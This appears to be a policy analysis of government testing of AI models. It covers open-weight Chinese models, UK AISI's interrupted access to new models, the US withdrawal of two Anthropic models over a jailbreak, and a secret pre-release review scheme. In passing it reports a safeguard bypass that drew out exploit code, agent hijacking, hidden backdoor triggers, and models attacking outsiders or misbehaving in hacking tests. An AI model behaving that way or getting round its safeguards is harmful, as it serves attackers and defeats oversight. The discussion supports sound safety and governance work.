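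Testers who work without the developer's help have to find the right settings themselves. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, so a careless or hostile tester could easily have made the model look worse. The centre used the prompt, and it checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. This check is good for exam-style questions but weaker for long tasks with software tools.

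Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, shows how much testers depend on the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before that deadline. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

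Even with the weights, testers lack much of what OpenAI and Anthropic shared. NVIDIA, which offers GLM-5.2 on its own platform, lists the size and collection of the training data as "Undisclosed". Without training records, testers cannot check whether a model has already seen their questions. They will also struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, tests that don't include it will not reveal the backdoor, however many are run.

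The centre did not test the versions that DeepSeek and Z.ai host themselves, which may have extra filters. It warns that results for those versions could differ, especially on security and safeguards. Its figures are therefore more useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers than to someone using DeepSeek's app. Tests on American servers also cannot show what DeepSeek does with the data its app collects.

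The centre has little information about real use either. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but one download may serve a million customers or never be used. OpenAI can look for misuse in its customers' conversations, but nobody has such records for copies of DeepSeek's models running on private computers.

### Why corrections fail to reach every copy

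OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent in one day, and the fix reached every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model may ignore the testers' report. Even if it wants to fix the problem, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

Z.ai did take some precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. This was a sensible step, and it came at the only time when a correction could reach every downloaded copy. But Z.ai chose to do it, and no foreign tester could have insisted. (Chinese developers do face compulsory tests at home.)

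Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Someone who uses GLM-5.2 because it will write exploits can keep using it, whatever Z.ai changes in later versions. Users can also undo a correction in a new version, because refusals are often easy to remove by retraining.

Faults that harm the user are easier to deal with. A company that uses GLM-5.2 as an office assistant has good reason to install a safer version or add its own filters, because it does not want strangers to hijack the assistant, while a criminal has no such reason to restore a model's refusals. A public report on hijacking can therefore lead to better protection even if the developer never replies. A report on harmful requests mostly helps governments know what to prepare for.

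Such reports also go out of date quickly. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, four weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the new model, it used the same base as GLM-5.2 with further training and more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai wrote that the model's exploitation ability had "developed faster than we expected".

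Governments are left with advice, warnings and rules about their own purchases. According to NIST, the US centre has an agreement to support tests of AI models during procurement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the first evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

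Some restrictions on DeepSeek came months before the centre evaluated it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, written early in 2025, reports that NASA and the US Navy had already told staff not to use DeepSeek, and that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had also imposed limits. These rules can protect official data, but they won't stop hackers from using the model. Private buyers need published results, which the US centre no longer provides.

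Steering people away from Chinese models also has a downside, because a model that nobody can withdraw is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's models attacked it in July, because government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest models, according to The Stack's *For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, post-training is all you need*.

### The four-to-seven-month gap

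Open-weight models also limit what a fix to a closed model can achieve. If an attacker can download a model that is as good at hacking as ChatGPT or Claude, better safeguards on those models no longer keep that ability from the attacker.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

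Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and fixes a serious jailbreak of its hacking safeguards in March. If an equally capable open model comes out in May, the fix will have kept that level of ability from attackers for two months, or for five if the open model comes out in August. The longer the company takes to fix the jailbreak, the shorter this period is, and a slow fix may come too late to make much difference.

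The fix can still be useful afterwards if it also protects the company's newer and stronger models. The loss of value mainly affects safeguards against misuse. Repairs that stop strangers from hijacking a customer's agent keep their value, because the customer still needs that protection when a capable open model is available elsewhere.

Price is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI calculated that one attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

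The estimate covers only hacking and may be slightly too long, because the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. It also does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. Early results for Kimi K3 show that the gap between open models and the strongest models can be much longer for one kind of attack than for another. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But in 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. UK AISI and CAISI found that the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

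### Can a government fairly test a rival's products?

The US centre has an interest in how these comparisons turn out. NIST expects it to assess "adversary" systems and to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The centre also relies on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it uses for comparison. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

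Some of the centre's choices in that evaluation did favour this message. It announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, GPT-5 mini, which was 35% cheaper on average. It tested models for the Chinese government's political line but ran no equivalent test for American claims. Describing the result as "four times as many" misleading narratives also makes it sound worse than giving the rates, 12% against 3%.

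In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models kept the filters that their developers run around them, while the testers added none to the Chinese models. This is a realistic comparison for a company choosing between an American service and a model on its own servers, but a poor way to find out whose training produces better refusals, because some of the difference comes from the filters. An American open-weight model tested without filters would allow a fairer comparison of training. The 2025 evaluation included one, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary does not give its results separately.

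Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the 2025 report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This matters because a reader could easily take "security risks" to mean spying. Hartford builds open models and so has an interest in the argument. The absence of evidence does not settle whether a backdoor exists. But the faults the centre did find, weak refusals and agents that are easy to hijack, can come from careless training without any hostile intent.

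The centre's defenders can point to results that favour Chinese models. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model it had chosen for its similar ability and price. It also reported that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the centre called its 2025 findings preliminary and limited to the areas it tested.

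UK AISI's own hacking tasks also showed GLM-5.2 performing about as well as Opus 4.6. Britain is not neutral either, since it is an American ally and depends on American developers for access. But UK AISI has less reason to understate what Chinese models can do, and its finding that the gap had narrowed does not favor the American companies.

The capability results are therefore fairly trustworthy, and more so than the political statements that came with them. Critics can download the weights and rerun the public benchmarks, but not the hijacking test used on GLM-5.2, which the centre keeps private. The centre could publish old versions of that test as it replaces them, so that outsiders could check its past results.

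## The 17 days in which Britain was asked to wait for new models

UK AISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. In the autumn of 2026, it turned out to need the US government's consent too. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position.

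### Dates, models and responses

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days. That figure matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, which may differ from the length of the restriction. Britain's difficulties started at least three weeks before the Politico report. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Counted from that release, the interruption lasted about 40 days.

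The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

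OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, which is odd if the policy did cover every new model. The US may have already finished testing Astra, in which case the request wouldn't have ruled out British tests, since it was about who tested first. The White House may also have applied the policy unevenly.

| Model | Release | UK AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
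| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved US organisations | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly affected, but unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested from 10 to 13 November |

The three models released on 22 September are the uncertain cases. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links them to the request, but neither company replied to Kelly's questions. The models had been out for two days when Politico published its story, so it was too late to test them before release.

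Anthropic appears to have complied. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to give more "domestic and international partners" access as quickly as possible. This suggests Anthropic was waiting for permission, though it doesn't prove that the government had asked it to exclude Britain. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

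According to The Telegraph's account, relayed in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. It covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The early evidence for the reversal was thin, because The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, also relied on The Telegraph, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. In November, OpenAI gave UK AISI the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, which confirmed the reversal for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

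### What the institute missed

UK AISI could still study Mythos 5.1 indirectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released for general use with stricter safeguards. The institute could therefore attack Fable's safeguards through an ordinary account, but it could not properly measure the model's hacking ability that way because the safeguards block much of the work a capability test requires.

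That omission was especially serious for this model. Anthropic said it was better at hacking than any model the company had released before. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in hacking tests. UK AISI's testers had seen the previous version, Mythos 5, misbehave in an incident of their own that July, but they did not get to examine its successor.

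UK AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests after that incident and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of them. For most of September, it might not have been able to run these tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The wait therefore probably disrupted testing less than the headlines suggested, but did more damage to the institute's confidence in future access.

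Even a short wait can leave too little time for a pre-deployment test. Suppose a developer finishes a model ten working days before its release. If the British and American testers work at the same time, each has ten days. If the Americans go first and take seven, the British have three, which is enough for automated questions but not for a standard assessment. Unless the developer delays the release, a rule that lets the US go first can therefore keep Britain from completing a standard assessment, even if the rule doesn't forbid British testing.

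The American case for going first has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is most useful to whoever has it first, and every extra copy or account is another chance for theft. But British and American organisations run much of the same software, so a British tester that finds a dangerous ability can help protect both countries. UK AISI also already handles classified material. Testing in parallel, with an agreement to share urgent findings, would have met most of the American concern while disadvantaging Britain less.

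### What developers gain from cooperating

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to share models with UK AISI, but they did so for years because it was useful to them. UK AISI's expert testers find faults the companies have missed, as the companies' own accounts of 2025 show, and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons. The companies can also mention government testing in their safety reports, which reassures customers more than the companies' own praise for their products.

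Cooperation also keeps companies close to officials who may regulate them. A developer that already submits to testing can argue that a law is unnecessary, or at least help to shape one. No company has publicly given this as its motive, but it probably plays some part. Companies' access to ministers is easier to document. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before announcing Britain's new principles on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

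The benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks, which include the staff time required, possible leaks and the chance of an embarrassing result just before a launch. The benefits are also easier to get elsewhere than they used to be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits.

Mythos 5.1 shows how that competition works. While UK AISI had no access, the non-profit METR had ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning. METR also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic staff member (METR, 2026). Anthropic could therefore still tell customers that outsiders had examined the model. But METR was assessing how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, so its work could not replace British hacking tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although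 METR approved the final text.

### What the tester has to lose

A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has reasons to avoid offending them. If UK AISI lost early access, it would know less, its advice to ministers would be worse, and researchers who joined to work on unreleased models might leave. The easiest way to protect the relationship is to criticise gently, report in private and leave companies' names out of unflattering comparisons. This pressure could affect even honest staff, who might give a company the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

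The official response to the Mythos 5.1 decision fits this pattern. Days after Anthropic left the institute out for the first time, the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That may well have been true, and a public quarrel might have made things worse. But a body with a legal right of access to the model would have had much less reason to be so polite.

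There is also good evidence that UK AISI can publish bad news about a developer and keep the relationship. On 28 September, four days after the Politico report and while its future access was in doubt, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. The result was plainly unwelcome for OpenAI, but six weeks later the company gave the institute another unreleased model. Outsiders can't see whether the institute softened or withheld other reports, so they can't tell how typical this case was.

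### The American government's power over both

Britain's access to new models depended on more than the developers' goodwill. In September the developers may have been willing to keep sharing, but a White House request was enough to stop them. Politico and Reuters both describe a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, because in June the US government had used export controls to make it withdraw its newest models, and after that a company would have been rash to treat a White House request as optional.

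The request was also part of a wider shift toward US government control over access to new models. As early as July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI was one of several bodies whose access now depended on the US government. Its memoranda of understanding with developers could not protect that access, because the US government was not a party to them.

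Britain got its access back through diplomacy. That shows it had some influence, and 17 days is fast for a dispute between governments. But a minister rescued the arrangement by lobbying in private, and it could fail again if relations are worse or the White House is less interested in what Britain thinks.

### What the Commons committee found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November, five weeks after the reversal. The committee called UK AISI's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, three of which directly concern the institute's position.

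The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee testers access to new models before release, and Mythos 5.1 is a clear example. A statutory power would let the government demand a model, but someone would still have to define which models it covers and how long testers could keep them.

On *verification*, it found no independent check on companies' safety claims. Access alone doesn't solve this. UK AISI had access to GPT-5.5 but could not check its final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. If companies had a duty to have important claims verified, OpenAI would have had to get that check done before release, or at least explain publicly why it released the model without one.

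On the *power to stop* a release, the committee warned that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. If UK AISI had concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra was too dangerous to release, it could have told OpenAI and ministers but could not have delayed the launch. The power to stop a release matters most for open-weight models, because their release cannot be reversed, and the committee lists safeguards for such releases as a separate gap.

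The power to stop a release is the hardest to use well, because testers can make mistakes and blocking a useful model harms people, including defenders who need it to find flaws. The government would need a standard of danger that a court could apply, and the committee found that Britain has not yet defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It would make sense to define them before giving anyone the power to block a model.

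The committee writes that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research bodies, must decide what risk is acceptable. That is a good argument for giving any new powers to a regulator separate from UK AISI. The institute could keep the engineers' trust, and the regulator would have less reason to stay on good terms with the companies. But companies would soon treat the two as one body if the institute told the regulator everything it learned. If it shared nothing, the regulator would need its own testers, and Britain has few people who can do this work.

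The committee believes that access, verification and the power to stop would not be enough by themselves. It suggests that Britain may need to combine five approaches: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also concedes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

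### The proposed change to the cyber security bill

The government's own legislative proposal is much narrower. On the eve of Narayan's speech on 12 October, Butcher reported that the minister would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches.

As described, the duty falls on the likely victims of an attack. An electricity company might have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, which would help the government see how criminals use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to hand over a model, correct a fault or report an incident in their own laboratories. The United States targeted developers more directly. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according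 to The Straits Times.

The amendments had not closed the gap by 18 November, when the committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of its ten gaps. Even if Parliament passes the amendments, they would not prevent a repeat of what happened in September. The government rejected compulsory independent tests in December, so it has no plans to make developers provide access.

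### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is one argument for the present system. UK AISI began testing unreleased models without waiting for Parliament, and it can change its methods whenever the models change. The law that its leaders expected in 2024 still does not exist, and if testing had depended on it, the institute would have missed several generations of models. But Parliament could require developers to provide access and let the institute decide how to test, which would keep most of the flexibility.

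Supporters of voluntary testing also worry that regulation would make companies less candid. Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses, and a company's lawyers might stop that if a regulator could use the list against it. This is a serious objection to giving UK AISI the power to punish, but a weaker one to giving it a right of access. A law can guarantee access to the model and leave the informal exchange between engineers voluntary, and companies would still want the testers to find their faults before criminals did.

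Recruitment matters because the institute competes for researchers with companies that pay far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite this. Researchers may prefer solving new problems with a developer's engineers to checking whether a company has followed the rules. But they also join to study models that few others can see, and another interruption in access could drive them away. A guaranteed right of access would probably help recruitment, especially if a different body handled enforcement.

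The business secretary gave the developers' location as a reason for rejecting compulsory tests, and it is the most difficult problem for anyone who wants a law. Supporters of a law usually reply that a country can set conditions on what companies sell there, wherever they are based, as the EU does. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, and a company might respond by launching its models there later.

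Mythos 5.1 shows the limits of that reply. Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. Such a law could have reached Fable 5.1, the generally available version, and required Anthropic to lend testers a copy without safeguards. But if the US government had forbidden that, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable out of Britain rather than break American law.

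A British law would therefore protect the institute from a developer that loses interest, but only partly from an American government that objects. An agreement between the two governments to let both test at the same time would deal more directly with what went wrong in September. Britain could pursue both, and the case for a law is stronger if the agreement comes first.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making UK AISI less dependent on early access. The institute could help British testing companies grow, partly by developing Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard. It could also do more research on how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This would give the institute useful work during another interruption, but ministers still wouldn't learn what the next unreleased model can do, the information they are least able to get elsewhere.

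### The letter of 29 November

UK AISI can report to its own government regardless of what developers think. On 29 November, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

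The directors were also concerned about how fast AI is developing. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and the directors wrote that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also thought it very uncertain how close AI is to improving itself without any human involvement.

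The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, says that if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, new models may arrive faster than testers can measure their abilities and developers can build and check safeguards. The institute has already faced a version of this problem with its Zero Energy network, which the strongest models solved the first time it was used.

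The letter is an expert judgement and reports no new test. Its claim about safety techniques is well supported, since UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The forecast about losing control is much less certain, as the directors acknowledge. A body that studies AI risks gains influence and money when ministers worry about them, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the warning, because developers were expressing similar fears.

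Burnham read two passages from the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the day after it was dated, and published the letter that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The prime minister set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI that benefits people. Under independent verification, outside experts would check how developers manage risks and might work inside the companies. Burnham wants to turn these principles into an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

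Besides the letter, Burnham credited conversations with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of which had said that governments needed to step in. The letter gave the prime minister an assessment from public servants who had tested the models themselves, which is hard to get from a company or a campaign group, but it put no obligation on any developer. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would accept the principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that the principles should start a conversation about "global guardrails".

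## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models and the voluntary framework

In June 2026 the American government forced two AI models off the market with export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. British ministers, by contrast, cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, three days after their release. Anthropic added a filter and had restored both models by 1 July. The White House has since set up a testing scheme that it calls voluntary, and it keeps the rules secret.

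### The fault and the risk

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The same is true of the 5.1 versions that replaced them. Anthropic sold Fable to the public and gave Mythos to a small number of vetted security partners.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that an American company took the concern to senior officials.

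The order arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and Anthropic had to work out which report they meant. Reuters later saw the letter. Dawn reports that in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

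The fault was a gap in a filter, while Lutnick's stated concern was who might use the model. The two presumably connect because anyone with an account could use Fable, including a foreign intelligence officer, and a good enough jailbreak would give that person something close to Mythos. That fear is reasonable, but the government has not published an assessment showing that this jailbreak justified it.

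Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The company tried the same problems on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

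This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives users something that is hard to get elsewhere. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A more persistent user of the same technique might have got further. Anthropic's first statement also described only the discovery of known, minor flaws, and the company did not mention the exploit code until its fuller account 18 days later.

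Before the release, Anthropic's teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's technique wasn't one either. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the technique got past the filters only for requests in that margin. If so, the government recalled a product used worldwide over the kind of narrow gap that every developer's safeguards have.

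Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to rank jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because it was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a scale like this, both sides could have debated the scores instead of whether the technique counted as a "jailbreak". They would still have to settle who does the scoring, since a developer has an interest in low scores.

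### Who decided that the repair was enough

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. However, the filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. It patches one known attack rather than redesigning Anthropic's safeguards, which were already broad.

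Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that the US centre reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic writes that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre thought this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with its own department's order to withdraw the model. But the centre has not published its results, so the only account of its opinion comes from the company it was testing.

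Lutnick made the formal decision. On 26 June he let listed organisations use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles the department's export controls.

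Besides the filter, Anthropic's other commitments may have helped change his mind. The company had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the 26 June letter mentions a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it.

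| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| What was the fault? | Anthropic's description | Amazon's report |
| Why did it justify a withdrawal? | Lutnick's fear of foreign military use | Any technical assessment behind it |
| Did the repair work? | Anthropic's figure of over 99% | The US centre's test results |
| Why was it enough? | Lutnick's reference to an evaluation | The evaluation, and the full terms Anthropic accepted |

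Compared with most fixes made under voluntary agreements, this one was fast, and a government body checked it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the fault was serious, or whether another developer with the same fault would be treated the same way.

### Export law as a recall power

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

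Mayer Brown calls both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The firm accepts that the public evidence of the models' hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide rule covering every foreigner.

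Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked the Commerce Department what the order's factual and technical basis was and whether the department had carried out the required consultation between agencies (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the controls have been withdrawn, the court may have nothing left to decide, and the department could then use the same power again without a court having ruled on it.

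### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which described a much less strict arrangement. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a multi-stage scheme for testing how well new models can hack.

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
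2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

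The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that used the full period and then gave its partners two weeks would release the model to the public more than six weeks after handing it over. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. It does not mention the US centre, although the centre had been testing unreleased models for nearly two years.

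The scheme covers only hacking. A model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it attacks strangers without being told to. The order also does not set out what should happen if the tests reveal a fault in a model. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but only for flaws that AI might find in ordinary software.

One clause rules out using the section to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

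### A framework of seven secret pages

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had read it.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework's text under freedom of information law and then sued (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release anything from a further 30 records, despite an agreement with the group the month before, according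 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal was more informative than the release, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record the government offered on its legal authority for the scheme.
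- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying which partners were cleared to receive a covered model before its release.

The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The first message is dated five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing customers before they had settled the rules for doing so.

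The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because attackers could learn from them which skills it fears most. The reason for withholding how a company challenges a decision, or what makes a hospital or bank a trusted partner, is less clear. The government says no part of the records can safely be separated from the rest, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim by early November.

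### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day, but officials had asked it to wait. OpenAI agreed but objected that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

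Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, that the whole arrangement amounts to licensing. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, makes the case at greater length. The government sets a standard for new models, decides who may have them early and influences when the public gets them. Conner accepts that none of these steps is a licence by itself, but sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

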